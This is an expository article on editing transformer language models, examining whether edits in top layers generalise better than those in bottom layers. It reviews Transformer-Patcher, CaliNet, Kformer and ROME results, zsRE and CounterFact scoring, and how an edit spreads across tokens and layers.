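# Which transformer layer to edit, and whether top layers generalise better than bottom layers

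## Layers, tokens and the ways to edit a model at one layer

Model editing means changing a trained language model's output on chosen inputs without retraining the whole model. People use it to correct a wrong answer, replace an outdated fact, or shift a general habit such as tone. Full retraining could do the same, but it is slow and expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of Meta's LLaMA at 21 days on 2,048 GPUs and more than $2.4 million. A table of corrected answers that overrides the model is cheap, but *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) notes that it fails when the question is slightly reworded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists editing among the ways that understanding a model's internals might make it safer.

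Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similarly built layers. Many editing methods change only one layer, so the person using them has to choose which one.

### One prompt through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose expected next word is "Seattle". Its main model is GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights).

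The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men and nea. GPT-2's vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens, and each has its own vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. For simplicity, this section treats each of the six words in the Space Needle prompt as one token, so six vectors enter the first layer, and every layer updates all six.

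The vector that represents one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Write h_l for a token's hidden state after layer l. Then

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the output of the layer's attention part and m_l is the output of its feed-forward part. Both parts add to the old hidden state instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 of 48 adds is still in the sum at the end, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

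Attention moves information between tokens. For the token "Needle", it assigns a weight to each token up to and including "Needle", computes a weighted sum of their transformed hidden states from the layer below, and adds the result to the hidden state of "Needle". With information from "Space", that hidden state can now represent the landmark and not just a needle. In GPT-2, a token receives no information from later tokens, so "Space" receives none from "Needle".

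The feed-forward layer, which papers also call the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. For each token, it rescales the sum of h_(l−1) and a_l and computes m_l from the result. GPT-J, a 28-layer model used in many editing experiments, runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so its feed-forward layer takes only h_(l−1) as input. In both models, as Geva and colleagues stress, only attention carries information from one position to another. Information about the Space Needle must therefore pass through attention to reach the final token, "downtown".

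After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of "downtown" by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "Seattle" should have the highest.

Bottom layers are near the input and top layers are near the output. Papers differ on where to start counting. Meng and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 47 in their layer-by-layer results, so their layer 18 is the nineteenth of 48.

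### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Several kinds of edit target the feed-forward layer, largely because of an interpretation that Geva, Schuster and colleagues put forward in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In the notation of Huang and colleagues, the layer computes

FFN(q) = Act(qK + b_k)V + b_v

Here q is the vector that enters the layer for one token, the columns of the matrix K are the keys, and the rows of the matrix V are the values. The biases b_k and b_v are constant offsets that many recent models don't have. Act is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

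Each neuron i has a key k_i, a bias b_i and a value v_i. The layer computes the activation a_i = Act(q·k_i + b_i), which is large when q lines up with the key, and adds a_i times v_i to its output. Suppose b_i is −2 and Act is ReLU. If q·k_i is 5, the activation is 3 and the layer adds three times v_i. If q·k_i is 1, the sum is −1, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer and drew ten keys at random from each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 passages of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The key in the paper's opening illustration responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value puts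 most of its probability on "while" as the next word.

However, a single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. The key-value description is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation. The description appeals to model editors because adding a new key with a new value should change the output only for inputs that match the key.

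### Encoders, decoders and models that have both

GPT-2, GPT-J and the Llama models are decoders. They generate text from left to right, and each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to the whole input, and the output usually goes to a classifier that assigns a label, such as "supported" or "refuted" for a factual claim. Encoder-decoder models such as BART and T5 have two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the question, and the decoder generates the answer while attending to its own earlier tokens and the encoder's final hidden states.

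Editing experiments use all three types. Huang and colleagues edited BERT and BART models of 110 and 139 million parameters, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited T5, BERT and GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues edited only GPT-style decoders. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) concentrate on decoders in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, but consider most of their account relevant to the other two types. Only experiments can show whether the best layer to edit in one type is also the best in another.

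### Five kinds of edit

The simplest edit to picture is adding a neuron. Huang and colleagues freeze all the original weights and add one neuron, called a patch, for each mistake. The feed-forward layer then outputs FFN(q) + a_p v_p, where a_p is the patch's activation and v_p is its value. They train the patch to activate on the mistaken input and stay inactive on others.

A rank-one edit changes existing weights. In ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, the key k is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name (here "Needle"), not the key of any single neuron. The method replaces the feed-forward layer's second weight matrix W with

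W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where the matrix C summarises the activation patterns that ordinary text produces. The vector Λ has exactly the size and direction that make W_new k equal to a chosen new output v. The term "rank-one" refers to the added part, which is the product of a single column and a single row.

GRACE, a method by Hartvigsen and colleagues, edits a model without changing its weights. For an input the model got wrong, it stores the hidden state entering the chosen layer as a key, along with a learned value and a radius. If a later input produces a hidden state within that radius of the key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as before.

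Fine-tuning one layer means ordinary training on the new answer while every weight outside that layer, or outside one part of it, stays frozen. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, tested 160 such locations in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, five per layer. This kind of edit has no explicit key, so nothing in its design limits it to particular inputs.

The last kind of edit, called steering, adds a vector to the hidden states while the model is running. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers run the model under two opposed instructions, such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline", average the hidden states at layer l under each, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding this difference, multiplied by a strength α, at each generation step moves the output towards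 the first instruction. Steering suits general behaviour better than single facts because the vector is added whatever the input is.

### Scoring an edit

Three measures recur in the literature under various names. Edit success, also called reliability, efficacy or rewrite score, is the share of edited inputs that get the intended output. Generalisation, also called generality or paraphrase score, is the share of rephrasings of an edited input that also get the intended output. Locality, also called specificity, is how far outputs on unrelated inputs stay unchanged.

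Suppose an editor wants a model to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Lisbon". After the edit it does, so edit success is 100%. Of ten rephrasings, such as "Which city is home to the Space Needle?", seven now produce "Lisbon" and three still produce "Seattle", so generalisation is 70%. Of twenty prompts about other subjects, nineteen produce the same output as before and the other, "Pike Place Market is in downtown", has changed from "Seattle" to "Lisbon", so locality is 95%.

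Meng and colleagues combine the three figures in a harmonic mean, here 86.2%, slightly below the ordinary average of 88.3%. The gap widens when one figure is low. When they fine-tuned layer 21 of GPT-J's 28, edit success was 100% and generalisation 96.6%, but the edit also affected most prompts it should have left alone, so locality was only 10.3% and the combined score was 25.5%.

Papers define locality in two ways. Huang and colleagues compare the model's accuracy on unrelated inputs before and after the edits. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) instead checks whether the model's outputs stay the same. An unchanged wrong answer counts towards locality only under the second definition, so locality figures from different papers are not always comparable.

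### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the test items come from two datasets. The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with short factual answers. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the target answer is 1958. The rephrasing is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", and the unrelated question is about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The rephrasing is clumsy because editing researchers have generated zsRE's rephrasings by back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back.

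The targets in zsRE are true, so a model may already get some of them right. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on edit success. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to avoid this problem. Each of its 21,919 records has a false target to which the model initially gives a low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit uses the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and two paraphrases, including "Gazi University is headquartered in", test generalisation. Ten further prompts test locality with other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which the model should still place there.

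These neighbouring subjects make CounterFact a much stricter test of locality than zsRE. Fine-tuning layer 1 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL lowered the zsRE locality score only from 24.2% to 23.2%, because a randomly chosen question is unlikely to be related to the edited fact. On CounterFact, the same method lowered locality from 78.1% to 40.4%. CounterFact's edit success score is more lenient, because it requires only that "Glasgow" become more probable than "Ankara", even if some third word is more probable than either.

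Most papers also score answers of several tokens leniently. They use teacher forcing, which means they feed the model the correct answer token by token and check each next prediction, so an early error doesn't affect later predictions. They also cut the output to the length of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models generate freely and stop on their own, and used a separate judge to score the answers. On zsRE, average edit success over six methods and three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8%.

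Edits can still succeed when the model generates text freely. *KLOD* (2026), whose main results rely on teacher forcing, reports 99.6% edit success in a free-generation check on 500 CounterFact cases. Generalisation in that check was 48.0%, and a setting that raised it to 61.6% lowered the model's score on general tasks from 60.8 to 57.7. Lenient scoring distorts a comparison between layers less than it distorts an absolute figure if the leniency is about equal at every layer, but few experiments check this.

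Both datasets remain standard, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses them on models of up to 12 billion parameters.

The layer equation gives no reason to prefer one depth over another, since every layer adds its output to the same running sum. But depth determines how much processing happens before and after an edit. In a 24-layer model, an edit at layer 2 has to match a hidden state that has had little processing, and 22 more layers act on the result. An edit at layer 20 has to match a far more processed hidden state, and only four layers follow it. Huang and colleagues put their patches in the last layer and suggested that top layers generalise better.

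## The source of the claim: adding a neuron at each layer of a small model

The suggestion rests on one experiment, described in a single paragraph of the January 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. Most of that study is about correcting a deployed model continuously. Questions arrive one after another, and whenever the model answers wrongly, the editor corrects it and keeps the correction, so each edit has to keep working after all the later ones. In earlier work, researchers usually made one edit, scored it, and restored the original model before trying the next. Huang and colleagues also corrected mistakes the models really made, whereas earlier studies often replaced an answer with a random one.

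### How a patch learns when to activate

Their method, Transformer-Patcher, adds patches to the last feed-forward layer. With one patch, the layer's output becomes

FFN_p(q) = FFN(q) + a_p v_p, where a_p = Act(q·k_p + b_p)

Here q is the vector that enters the layer for one token, and k_p, b_p and v_p are the patch's key, bias and value. The key and bias determine when the patch has an effect, and the value determines what the effect is. BERT and BART use GELU for Act, a smoothed version of ReLU whose output at −3 is about −0.004.

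Training adjusts the key, bias and value to reduce a weighted sum of penalties, called losses. The edit loss, l_e, is the task's ordinary training loss on the corrected answer, and it falls as that answer becomes more probable. It can't train a patch by itself, because an inactive patch has no effect on the output and so gives the edit loss almost nothing to improve. The activation loss fills this gap:

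l_a = exp(−q_e·k_p − b_p)

The vector q_e is the layer's input at the token where the model made its mistake. If the sum q_e·k_p + b_p is −1, the loss is 2.72. At 1 it is 0.37 and at 3 it is 0.05, so training increases the sum. Huang and colleagues initialise the patch's key as q_e divided by its squared length, which makes the activation about 1 before training starts.

Neither loss stops the patch from activating on every other input as well. The memory loss does this. It uses a stock of stored vectors, 40,000 in the main experiments, which entered the same layer when the model processed other examples. If q_i is one of these vectors, the loss has two parts:

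l_m1 = the average of the 1,000 largest values of exp(q_i·k_p + b_p − β)

l_m2 = the average of the 1,000 largest values of exp(q_i·k_p − q_e·k_p − γ)

The term l_m1 penalises the patch for activating on stored vectors, and l_m2 penalises it when a stored vector activates it nearly as much as the mistake does. The constants β and γ only rescale these terms because they sit inside exponentials, although Huang and colleagues call β a threshold and γ a margin. For GELU, setting β to −3 multiplies l_m1 by about 20, and setting γ to 3 divides l_m2 by about 20. The term l_m1 should therefore have most of the effect, and it did. When Huang and colleagues removed l_m2 on the question-answering task, edit success fell from 1.00 to 0.95 and generalisation stayed at 0.82.

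The complete loss is

l_p = l_e + a·l_a + m(l_m1 + l_m2)

with a = 1 and m = 10.

Removing the whole memory loss had a much larger effect. Generalisation on question answering rose from 0.82 to 0.94, but the model kept only 21% of its past edits and 15% of its original test accuracy. A patch that activates on almost everything also activates on rephrasings. A generalisation score therefore depends partly on how strictly training limits when the patch activates, which matters when comparing layers. With the memory loss in place, the average size of a patch's activation was 6.78 on its own mistake, 0.10 on random examples and 0.00 on earlier edits.

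### Why a generated answer can need several patches

A fact-checking model like BERT outputs one label, so one patch can correct that label. BART generates its answer token by token, and the feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so each wrong token results from a different vector entering the last layer.

Suppose the correct answer is 1958, which the model splits into "19" and "58", but the model assigns the highest probability to "18" and then "62". A different vector produced each wrong token. A single patch couldn't correct both, because its value is one fixed vector, and a stronger activation only pushes harder towards the same tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore count the wrong tokens under teacher forcing and add one patch for each, up to five per question. The activation loss then trains each patch to activate on the vector for its own token.

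### Results on BERT and BART

Huang and colleagues used BERT-base for fact-checking on FEVER, a dataset of claims to label as true or false, and BART-base for question answering on zsRE. They split the examples reserved for editing into 20 batches and ran each batch as a separate stream. The unedited models made an average of about 63 mistakes per batch on FEVER and 139 on zsRE.

The paper compares patches with fine-tuning and with two editors, MEND and KE (KnowledgeEditor). Both editors train a second network in advance to convert a mistake into a change to the model's weights. Another baseline, SERA, stores every edit in a list, uses a classifier to decide whether a new input matches one, and returns the stored answer if it does. In the table, each cell gives the FEVER result first and the zsRE result second. The last column is accuracy on test data after all edits, divided by accuracy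 before them.

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Past edits kept | Test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.946 / 0.924 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.43 | 0.994 / 0.910 |
| MEND | 0.04 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.37 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.652 / 0.000 |
| KE | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.650 / 0.000 |
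| SERA | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.916 / 0.901 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.000 / 0.996 |

Fine-tuning corrected each mistake but lost many of the earlier corrections. MEND and KE stopped working after the first few edits. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), the paper that introduced MEND, had reported consistent performance on models from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, using the same FEVER and zsRE data. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the second network, which learned to edit the original model and is no longer suited to it once several edits have changed the weights. Retraining that network after every edit would take hours each time.

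Patches harmed the rest of the model least, but they did not generalise best. SERA answered about 90% of rephrasings correctly, compared with 82% for patches, but it reduced the model's test accuracy by 8 to 10%.

Patches also kept working over a longer run of edits. The unedited BART model made 2,766 mistakes on the full set of editing examples. Transformer-Patcher needed only 2,308 edits on that set because some patches prevented later mistakes. It kept 97% of the edits and 94.8% of the test accuracy, and the model grew by 4.5%. Fine-tuning with an extra penalty for changing other outputs needed 2,821 edits and kept 14% of them.

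### The layer sweep

All of these results come from patches in the last layer. To check that choice, Huang and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with patches in each of the six layers of BART's decoder, numbered 0 to 5.

Patches in layers 0 and 1 could not produce effective edits. Edits worked from layer 2 upwards, and generalisation rose from 0.74 at layer 2 to 0.81 at layer 5. The choice of layer affected generalisation more than it affected any other measure.

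Huang and colleagues suggest that layers 0 and 1 may fail because a patch there strongly affects every token in the sequence, which makes training harder, while a patch in the last layer affects only the token it is meant to correct. They also suggest that the top layers' better generalisation fits a 2019 study of BERT by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which found superficial information in lower layers and features related to meaning in upper ones.

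They also give two practical reasons for using the last layer, which hold whether or not top layers generalise better. No later layer can cancel what the patch adds, so a suitable value vector can move the output to any result. Editing is also faster because the results of the earlier layers stay the same during training, so the editor can compute them once and reuse them. A patch in layer 2 of 6 would also require rerunning layers 3, 4 and 5 at every training step.

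### How much the sweep can support

The gap of 0.07 is probably not due to chance, but Huang and colleagues don't state how many edits the sweep used. If it used all 20 batches, each generalisation figure comes from more than 2,000 edits and has a standard error of about 0.01. If it used one batch of about 139 mistakes, the standard error is about 0.035 and the gap could be due to chance. The same setting, with patches in layer 5, scored 0.82 in the main experiment and 0.81 in the sweep.

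The comparison is also narrower than "top against bottom" implies. Layers 0 and 1 failed on edit success, so only layers 2 to 5 provide evidence about how well a working edit generalises. BART-base also has six encoder layers, which the sweep did not include. The question passes through all of them before the decoder starts, so the decoder's layer 0 is not a bottom layer of the whole model.

A larger weakness is that the training settings may have favoured the last layer. The paper gives one set of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), almost identical for both tasks and selected by running a few validation examples. It doesn't mention choosing new ones for each layer. The scale of the patch's starting value could plausibly matter. The value starts as random numbers between 0 and 5, a range chosen to make the patch outweigh the neurons already in the layer. In the last layer,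 a large random vector changes the output scores directly and training can correct it directly, but in layer 0, five more layers have to process a hidden state that the vector may have swamped. A smaller starting value might have made layers 0 and 1 editable. The weights on the memory loss raise the same uncertainty, since a patch that training confines more tightly will respond to fewer rephrasings.

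The locality measures barely changed between layers, though one might expect lower patches to leave unrelated questions more intact if they were simply more confined. The measures had little room to show a difference, because they were already close to 1.00 and used randomly chosen questions.

The rephrasings were also easy because they came from back-translation, which often changes only minor wording, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Editing Large Language Models*. A test with so little variation can't show whether the top layers respond to meaning or to the words that the question and its rephrasing share.

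Huang and colleagues tested neither explanation. They didn't measure how far a patch in a low layer spreads to other tokens, and the evidence they cite for the second explanation concerns BERT, an encoder. They claim only that patching the top layers "may improve" generalisation. The sweep is reasonable evidence that the last decoder layer was a good choice for this method, in this model, with these settings, but it is only one data point for a general rule about layers.

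### Patches in larger models

Later studies have tested Transformer-Patcher on models 10 to 60 times the size of BART-base, usually as a baseline for another method. Yao and colleagues edited T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-2 (7 billion) in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most recent results, which include two Qwen3 models, in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*. Each cell below gives edit success, generalisation and locality in per cent. The Llama-2 row shows results after a single edit.

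| Study | Model | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2023 | T5-XL | 30.5 / 30.5 / 77.1 | 80.3 / 21.7 / 85.1 |
| Yao and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-J | 97.1 / 95.0 / 96.2 | 100 / 84.0 / 8.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2 7B | 86.4 / 84.0 / 86.3 | 91.4 / 68.6 / 38.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 XL | 94.4 / 96.9 / 98.4 | 99.0 / 33.7 / 88.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-J | 93.2 / 92.1 / 94.3 | 89.9 / 31.9 / 87.8 |
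| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | 88.9 / 90.4 / 99.0 | 95.1 / 25.3 / 62.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 88.7 / 86.8 / 94.7 | 88.9 / 27.3 / 79.8 |

The 2025 figures for generalisation and locality are based on a lenient measure, in which a token is correct if it is among the model's five most probable. They are therefore not directly comparable with the other figures or with the 0.82 for BART.

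The method also worked well for the decoder-only models on zsRE, but on CounterFact every decoder in the table did badly on generalisation, locality or both. The memory loss trains a patch to stay inactive on a random sample of other inputs, and that sample may not include anything as close to the edited prompt as CounterFact's neighbouring subjects.

The two GPT-J rows are the most informative about layers. With the same method, model and dataset, generalisation was 84.0% and locality 8.4% in the 2023 test, while generalisation was 31.9% and locality 87.8% in the 2025 test. Lenient scoring can't explain the lower generalisation, because it could only have raised it. The more likely cause is a difference in implementation or training settings that confined the patches more tightly in the later test. If so, those choices changed generalisation by about 50 percentage points, compared with a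 difference of 7 points between layers 2 and 5 in BART.

Yao and colleagues suggest that T5-XL did poorly on zsRE because a patch in the final decoder layer leaves the old knowledge in the encoder. But BART has an encoder too, and patches in its final decoder layer corrected nearly every mistake. Poor tuning could also explain some or all of the failure, because Yao and colleagues reused the BART-base settings for T5-XL, a model about 20 times larger.

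In their other tests on GPT-J, last-layer patches generalised well to other names for a subject but poorly to questions that required combining the edited fact with another one. When an alias replaced the subject of an edited question, such as "PR domain containing 16" for "PRDM16", patches gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, the best result of any method tested. ROME, which makes a rank-one edit in a lower layer, did so 37.4% of the time. On the questions that combined facts, patches scored 3.1% and ROME 50.9%. In one example, the edit changes the university Watts Humphrey attended to the University of Michigan, and the test asks which city Humphrey lived in as a student. A patch pushes the output towards the tokens of the university's name, and there is no later layer to derive the city from the edited fact. But Transformer-Patcher and ROME differ in much more than their layer, so these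 results can't isolate the effect of depth.

The 2025 study found a similar limit with MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that combine several facts. Patches raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 25.0% to 25.3% and lowered GPT-J's from 26.4% to 14.0%.

The stability that Huang and colleagues found over thousands of edits didn't carry over to Llama-2. In 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues, locality on zsRE fell from 86.3% after one edit to 36.7% after ten and 4.4% after 1,000. Edit success fell from 86.4% after one edit to 44.7% after 1,000. By then, the model's average score on four general benchmarks had dropped from 37.7 to 19.2, and most methods that change weights did about equally badly. Yao and colleagues had found patches generally stable on GPT-J over sequences of up to 100 edits, but slow. Each edit took about three minutes, ten times as long as with ROME.

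These three studies show how the method behaves in larger models, but none of them repeated the sweep by moving the patches to other layers.

### CaliNet and Kformer

Two slightly earlier methods also add neurons to feed-forward layers, and both came with a comparison of layers.

CaliNet comes from Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*. It corrects a whole set of facts at once by adding a small block of neurons beside the existing feed-forward layer:

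FFN′(H) = FFN(H) + GELU(H K̃ᵀ) Ṽ

H contains the vectors entering the layer, and K̃ and Ṽ contain the keys and values of the new neurons. Unlike a patch, a neuron in this block is not assigned to a single mistake. The block has 64 neurons for 100 facts and 256 for 1,000. Dong and colleagues worded each fact in several ways and used different wordings for training and testing, so the test score measures generalisation to new wordings. With 100 facts and the smaller of their two T5 models, exact-match accuracy on the unseen wordings rose from 0.6% to 81.7%.

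They then placed the block in each layer of the T5 decoder in turn. Deeper layers corrected facts better, and the last two layers performed about equally well. They suggest this is because other information in the model interferes less with a correction made near the output. This explanation doesn't depend on upper layers holding more meaning, and it resembles Huang and colleagues' point that no later component can cancel a last-layer edit.

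The CaliNet comparison supports the BART result with a different model and training procedure. It shares some of its limits, since T5 is also an encoder-decoder and the comparison covers only its decoder. Adding neurons to the top layers also does not always work. When Yao and colleagues added CaliNet's neurons to the last two of GPT-J's 28 layers, edit success on zsRE was 22.7% and generalisation was 0.1%.

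*Kformer* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adds knowledge to a model rather than correcting particular mistakes. For each question, it retrieves relevant texts, converts each one into a key and a value, and appends these to the feed-forward layer as temporary neurons. The model is RoBERTa-base, an encoder with 12 layers, numbered from 1. Yao and colleagues inserted the neurons into three layers at a time and measured accuracy on Social IQA, which tests common sense about social situations, and MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions.

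| Layers with added neurons | Social IQA, validation | MedQA, validation | MedQA, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.26 | 31.28 | 27.41 |
| 1–3 of 12 | 72.51 | 31.68 | 29.30 |
| 4–6 of 12 | 72.15 | 31.21 | 27.72 |
| 7–9 of 12 | 72.10 | 34.04 | 30.32 |
| 10–12 of 12 | 72.82 | 33.02 | 30.01 |
| All 12 | 72.56 | 32.31 | 28.27 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the top three layers usually work well, and relate this to earlier evidence that higher feed-forward layers hold more semantic information. The Social IQA results support this conclusion only weakly, because the best and worst groups of layers differ by 0.72 points, or 14 of 1,954 questions, which is less than the standard error of about one point on each score. The bottom three layers also scored higher on Social IQA than either middle group. The differences are larger on MedQA, but there layers 7–9 beat the top three on both validation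 and test questions.

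## How far an edit spreads to other tokens

In the BART sweep, patches in decoder layers 0 and 1 of 6 could not correct mistakes. Huang and colleagues explain this in two sentences and leave some of the steps implicit. Written out, their argument has four claims:

- A patch in a low layer changes the hidden state of every token.
- Attention in the layers above carries those changes from token to token.
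- The resulting disturbance makes the patch hard to train.
- A patch in the last layer changes only the tokens the model got wrong.

The argument depends on its implicit claim about attention, because without attention in the layers above, a patch to a low layer would reach no more tokens than a patch to a high one.

The argument also conflates the number of tokens that trigger the edit with how far a change travels from the token where it starts. The number of triggering tokens depends on how well the edit's key separates one token's vector from another's, while the distance a change travels depends on the layers above. An edit triggered by only a few tokens can still spread far from them, and the reverse is also possible.

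### Counting the hidden states within reach

Meng and colleagues picture a model's hidden states as a grid, with one row per token and one column per layer. In a causal model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose such a model has L layers, numbered from 1, and processes T tokens, and an edit changes the output of layer l at token i.

The change enters that token's residual stream, so it can alter the token's hidden state after layer l and after every layer above, which makes L − l + 1 states. From layer l + 1 upwards, attention can also carry the change to each of the T − i later tokens, which adds (T − i)(L − l) states. The total is

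(L − l + 1) + (T − i)(L − l)

With bidirectional attention, as in BERT, the change can also reach earlier tokens, so T − 1 replaces T − i. If every token triggers the edit, all states from layer l upwards can change, so the count is T(L − l + 1) with either kind of attention. The table gives the counts for six layers and ten tokens, with the single change at token 4.

| Edited layer | One token triggers, causal | One token triggers, bidirectional | All ten tokens trigger |
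|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 36 | 51 | 60 |
| 2 of 6 | 29 | 41 | 50 |
| 3 of 6 | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| 4 of 6 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 5 of 6 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

These counts are upper limits on how many states can change, and they don't measure how much each state changes. A change in the last layer stays at its own token, whichever kind of attention the model uses. But if all ten tokens trigger a last-layer edit, ten states change, so choosing the last layer isn't enough to confine an edit to the mistaken token. If no token triggers the edit, no states change, whichever layer is edited.

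Huang and colleagues placed their patches in BART's decoder, which starts only after the encoder has finished processing the question. A patch there can change the states at the decoder's own positions but not those of the question, although the paper says that a low patch influences "every token in the input sequence". zsRE answers are short, so there are few decoder positions. With three positions, a patch in the lowest of the six decoder layers can alter 16 states if it triggers only at the first position and 18 if it triggers at all three, so precise triggering makes little difference here.

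An edit to one token in the encoder's top layer can still spread, because every decoder layer attends to the encoder's final hidden states. The edit can alter that token's state and all 18 decoder states. In a model without a decoder, the spread would stop at the top layer.

### Edits with a precise trigger

A patch whose activation on a token is zero adds nothing to that token, whether the patch is in layer 0 or layer 5. Claiming that a patch in a low layer changes every token therefore amounts to claiming that its key activates on all of them.

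In the last layer, each patch's key responds mainly to the mistake the patch was added to fix. On the fact-checking task, the average size of a patch's activation was 10.25 on its own mistake and 0.05 on random examples. For question answering, Huang and colleagues also plotted each patch's activation on each mistake, including separate wrong tokens within one answer. The plot showed a clear diagonal, meaning that each patch responded mainly to its own token. They give no such figures for layers 0 and 1, where they are needed to support the argument.

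Rank-one edits have a less exact trigger. If k is the activation pattern that the edit targets and k′ is the pattern at some other token, ROME adds to that token's output a fraction

s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

of the intended change. The fraction is 1 when k′ equals k and usually small otherwise, but ROME has no activation function to push it to exactly zero. Even so, these edits succeed in fairly low layers. The default in GPT-J is layer 6 of 28, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). A low edit can work, then, when it acts mainly at one token.

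### How much of a change reaches other tokens

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive a limit on how strongly a change at token i can affect token j. A change can follow many paths through the grid. At each layer, it either stays at its current token or moves to a later one. The limit is

C^L × the sum, over all paths from i to j, of the product of the attention weights along the path

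where C is the largest factor by which any single layer can stretch a change. Each weight in the product is summed over the layer's attention heads, with an extra term for staying at the same token. A path through several small weights contributes very little.

Many attention weights are small because models direct much of their attention to the first token, often a marker with no meaning of its own. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, that marker receives almost 80% of the attention. If the first of ten tokens takes 80%, the other nine average about 2% each, compared with 10% under an equal split, so a change at any of them has much less influence on the rest. Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, for example "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much other tokens' hidden states changed. The states changed much more without the marker.

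In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) picked a random position in a maths problem, skipped one layer at all tokens up to that position, and measured the effect on the tokens after it. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half had a clear effect, but skipping one in the second half had hardly any, except for some layers at the very top. The measured influence therefore dropped sharply around the middle, whereas the number of states an edit can reach falls steadily with each layer up. If edits behave like skipped layers, an edit three quarters of the way up such a model would disturb other tokens little more than a last-layer edit does.

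The experiment used only ten problems, but Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, found a similar division in 32-layer models. They replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens with random vectors at one layer and let the model continue. Three models named capital cities as accurately as before when the replacement was in roughly the top 30% of layers, but accuracy could fall to chance when it was lower down. The boundary depends on the task. When adding single-digit numbers, a maths model tolerated random vectors only in about the top 10% of layers.

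There is less evidence for bidirectional models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the layer-skipping test to models of protein sequences. In the bidirectional ones, skipping a layer in either of two regions, one early and one late, had little effect on the output. Bidirectional attention lets a change in a low layer reach more tokens, but that doesn't guarantee a larger effect. Whether the same holds for BERT is unknown.

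### How changes grow and fade with depth

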